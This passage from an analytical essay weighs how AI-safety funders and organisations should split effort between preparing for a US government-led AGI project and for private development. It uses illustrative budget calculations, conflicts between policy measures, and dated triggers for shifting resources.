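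He objects to Plan B mainly because he sees no good way for a race to end. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to an AI it didn't fully trust. China could anticipate either and escalate, perhaps to a world war. They could also make a deal late in the race, but by then they would have spent years producing chips as adversaries, which would make cheating harder to detect.

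These plans don't divide neatly into government-built and company-built AI. Plan A needs more political will than any of the others, yet companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A's goal as "multiple companies across multiple countries" advancing slowly and safely. Plan C, with little government involvement, could end with one company holding most of the chips, so the field could be more centralized under Plan C than under Plan A.

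The scheme also has no obvious place for a government that takes over AI but ignores its dangers. A president who feared only China could merge the labs and race as recklessly as any company in Plan D. Marsh seems aware of this possibility. He lists a Manhattan Project among the policies he is unsure about, because it could reduce racing at home but concentrate power, and because governments are usually less competent than companies. He doubts that an American project would solve alignment, especially if its leaders didn't make that a priority. Anyone who uses the scheme should therefore treat who would build AGI and how careful they would be as separate questions.

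Although the AI Futures Project clearly favors one plan, Marsh mostly recommends measures that he thinks would do little harm under any of them. Congress would set up a small joint committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with the power to subpoena company leaders. The government would record where the country's advanced chips are and who owns them, probably using its existing powers to collect information. It would also develop equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones. Installing this equipment during a crisis would require a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, whose training would have to start early.

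Marsh's recommendations are close to Winter and Bullock's, which is encouraging because their aims differ. Winter and Bullock want to avoid slowing innovation, and consider a treaty against frontier development unrealistic and undesirable. Marsh wants to prepare for an agreement that would slow AI a great deal. All three agree that the government needs to know more and hire better people.

### An illustrative allocation

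A simple calculation shows how much to hedge. All the numbers are invented, so the chance of a government-led project is not a forecast.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a government-led project and a 70% chance that development stays private. A funder can split its budget between an independent board for a national project, which is useless if there is no such project, and outside audits of private companies, which are useless if the state takes over. If the board gets a share *x* of the budget and *f* describes how much good a given share does, the expected benefit is 0.3*f*(*x*) + 0.7*f*(1 − *x*).

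The answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful.

| How benefit grows with money | Board for a national project | Audits for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly: twice the money does twice the good | 0% | 100% |
| With the square root: four times the money does twice the good | 16% | 84% |
| Logarithmically: each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good | 30% | 70% |

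With linear returns, the expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.4*x*, so every dollar spent on the board reduces it. With diminishing returns, the funder should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each measure does the same expected good. If returns are logarithmic, 0.3/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*), so the board's share, *x*, is 30%. If returns follow a square root, the audits should get (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as much as the board, and the board gets about 16%.

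Logarithmic returns always lead to dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities, which seems sensible, but they also make having no preparation infinitely bad, which is hard to believe of most measures. Square-root returns are less extreme. Under them, the 16/84 split keeps 92% of the good that the audits could have done with full funding, and 39% of the good that the board could have done with full funding. The funder gives up little in the likely scenario in order to have some preparation for the other.

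In mathematical terms, the argument for focus is that some work has increasing returns, at least at first, because a half-finished version is useless. Monitoring chips for a treaty is probably like this. A funder that can afford to finish only one such project should fund one fully.

**Robust measures.** The funder could instead pay for better security, which helps in both scenarios but does less good in each than the measure designed for it. With linear returns, putting everything into audits has an expected value of 70% of what audits achieve if development stays private. Security is the better choice if it keeps more than 70% of a specific measure's value in both scenarios. That threshold would fall to 50% if the two scenarios were equally likely and rise to 90% if one had a 90% chance. Robust measures therefore appeal most to people who are most uncertain about who will build AGI.

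Like insurance, preparing for a government takeover of frontier AI can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks it is unlikely. Suppose a badly run national project would cause a loss of 20, and preparation that costs 1 would halve it. The preparation saves 10 if the project happens, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the project is above 10%. At 30%, it saves 3 on average.

A small organization that adds little to the field's total effort can treat its returns as roughly linear, so it should put all its resources into the scenario the field most neglects. Suppose returns in each scenario grow with the square root of spending, and the field spends 5% of its money preparing for a national project and 95% preparing for development by companies. An extra dollar then does nearly twice as much expected good on the national project, even though private development is more than twice as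 likely. If the field already spent 30% on the national project, the organization should work on companies instead.

### What the example leaves out

Preparing for a government-led project can change the chance that one happens, which the calculation ignores. For example, a detailed design for a safe national project might persuade officials that they could run one. In the insurance example, the expected loss without preparation is 30% of 20, or 6. With preparation, it is 10 times the new chance of a project, plus 1 for the preparation itself. Preparation is therefore still worthwhile unless it raises the chance from 30% to more than 50%. If it removed only a quarter of the loss instead of half, that threshold would fall to 33%. People who draft plans for a project they fear should therefore be fairly confident that their safeguards would work.

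The same reasoning applies to trying to bring about a preferred scenario. If a national project would be worse than private development by 20, a campaign that uses resources worth 1 breaks even if it lowers the chance of the project by 5 percentage points. To do as much good as the preparation, it would have to lower the chance by 15 points. Few organizations could do that alone, though a large movement might. The campaign could also be promoting the worse scenario.

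A measure that is safe under one president may be dangerous under the next. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to be misusing its powers to punish the company for its legal position in a negotiation. But in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to take the same steps, such as making a company change a dangerous model.

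One proposal is that the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would help prevent the misuse of AI inside the government, but it wouldn't stop a president from misusing a power to seize chips. Ordinary agencies are also less independent than they used to be. One reader of Bullock's essay pointed out that on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If Congress created an expert AI agency in 2027, a new president could replace its leaders in 2029.

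Powers to collect information seem safer to pass on than powers to command, although an unfriendly government could use detailed reports to put pressure on a company. Marsh has a similar worry about hiring, since better AI staff could help the executive branch take control of the industry, but he thinks the benefit outweighs the risk.

The example assumes that money spent on one measure doesn't damage another, but Marsh gives several cases where it might. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state would prevent most theft of model weights, but it would also make progress harder for outsiders to see, so a project could reach an intelligence explosion in secret. Limits on selling AI chips to China help the United States if there is a race soon, but they also encourage smuggling, and inspectors would have trouble finding smuggled chips if the two countries later made a deal.

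Strengthening America's position in case talks fail could also help or hurt the talks themselves. For example, Congress could pass a law that lets the government gather the country's chips into one project. If China were reluctant to negotiate, the threat of such a project might persuade it to. If both sides already wanted a deal, the law could ruin the talks by making racing look more attractive to Washington.

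Harm of this kind quickly reduces the value of insurance. The preparation that saves 10 under a national project would stop being worthwhile if it did about 2.9 of harm under private development. A funder should therefore check its portfolio for measures that cancel each other out, which can easily happen when different staff choose them. Barnett and Scher make some of these conflicts easier to spot by asking what each of their four scenarios would need.

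### When to move effort

One reader of Bullock's essay thought the harder problem was deciding when to use the capacity a government had built. Organizations that divide their effort across scenarios have the same problem. Most will find reasons to continue what they are already doing, so they should name in advance the events that would change their minds.

The table lists suggested triggers, with dates by which someone should check them. None had occurred by early December 2026. The Fable 5 order came closest to the first trigger, but it lasted only 18 days.

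| Trigger | Final check | Where effort should go |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory federal order tells a frontier developer whom to serve or what to train, and lasts more than 90 days | December 31, 2027 | Legal limits on such orders, and fast review by courts |
| The government classifies a company's model weights or training methods | December 31, 2027 | Security clearances for outside safety researchers, and inspectors who can read the evidence |
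| The federal government gets shares in a frontier developer that carry votes or a veto | December 31, 2028 | Rules that keep the shares away from agencies that regulate or buy AI |
| The government forces leading developers to merge, or reserves most of their chips | December 31, 2028 | The design of a national project, including its board and its power to pause |
| None of these has happened | December 31, 2028 | Audits, liability and other measures for private companies |

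Aschenbrenner's window for a government project closes at the end of 2028, but two earlier dates are useful for a first review. The Defense Production Act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it, and Clayton's task force should report to Trump by about February 1, 2027. If Congress gave the president broader allocation powers, or the task force recommended compulsory orders, organizations could start preparing for the first trigger.

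How much effort should shift after a trigger depends on how unlikely that trigger would be if development were going to stay private. Suppose, again for illustration, that a trigger has a 50% chance of occurring within a year if the country is heading for a national project, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the trigger occurs, the chance of a national project rises from 30% to 68%. With square-root returns, the share of form-specific effort that should go to a national project then rises from 16% to 82%. If the year passes without the trigger, the chance of a national project falls to 19%, so some effort should shift toward private development.

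A forced merger would justify a larger shift toward planning for government-built AI than a government voting stake would. The government could take shares to raise money or please voters, and the company might still choose what to train. A merger might leave no private frontier developers to audit.

Organizations should start slow work early, even for an unlikely scenario, and leave quick work until a trigger makes it relevant. RAND's fifth level of security would take at least five years to reach, and the monitoring technology for a treaty would take one to two years. If work on these began only after the government had merged the laboratories, it might finish after AGI had arrived. By contrast, a team of lawyers could write rules for a federal shareholding in a few weeks.

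Groups should also let someone else decide whether a trigger has occurred, since their work may give them a stake in the answer. A group that has spent years on company audits has an interest in describing a merger as temporary, just as one that advises the Pentagon does in calling a contract a takeover. Funders could ask an outside panel to judge the events twice a year and publish its reasons.

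The government could keep an order or a classification decision secret, so the panel might have to rely on indirect signs, such as a company that suddenly stops publishing research, cancels a finished model without explanation, or starts hiring only people with security clearances. Each of these can have an innocent cause, but several at once, at more than one company, would be a good reason to hold the next review early.
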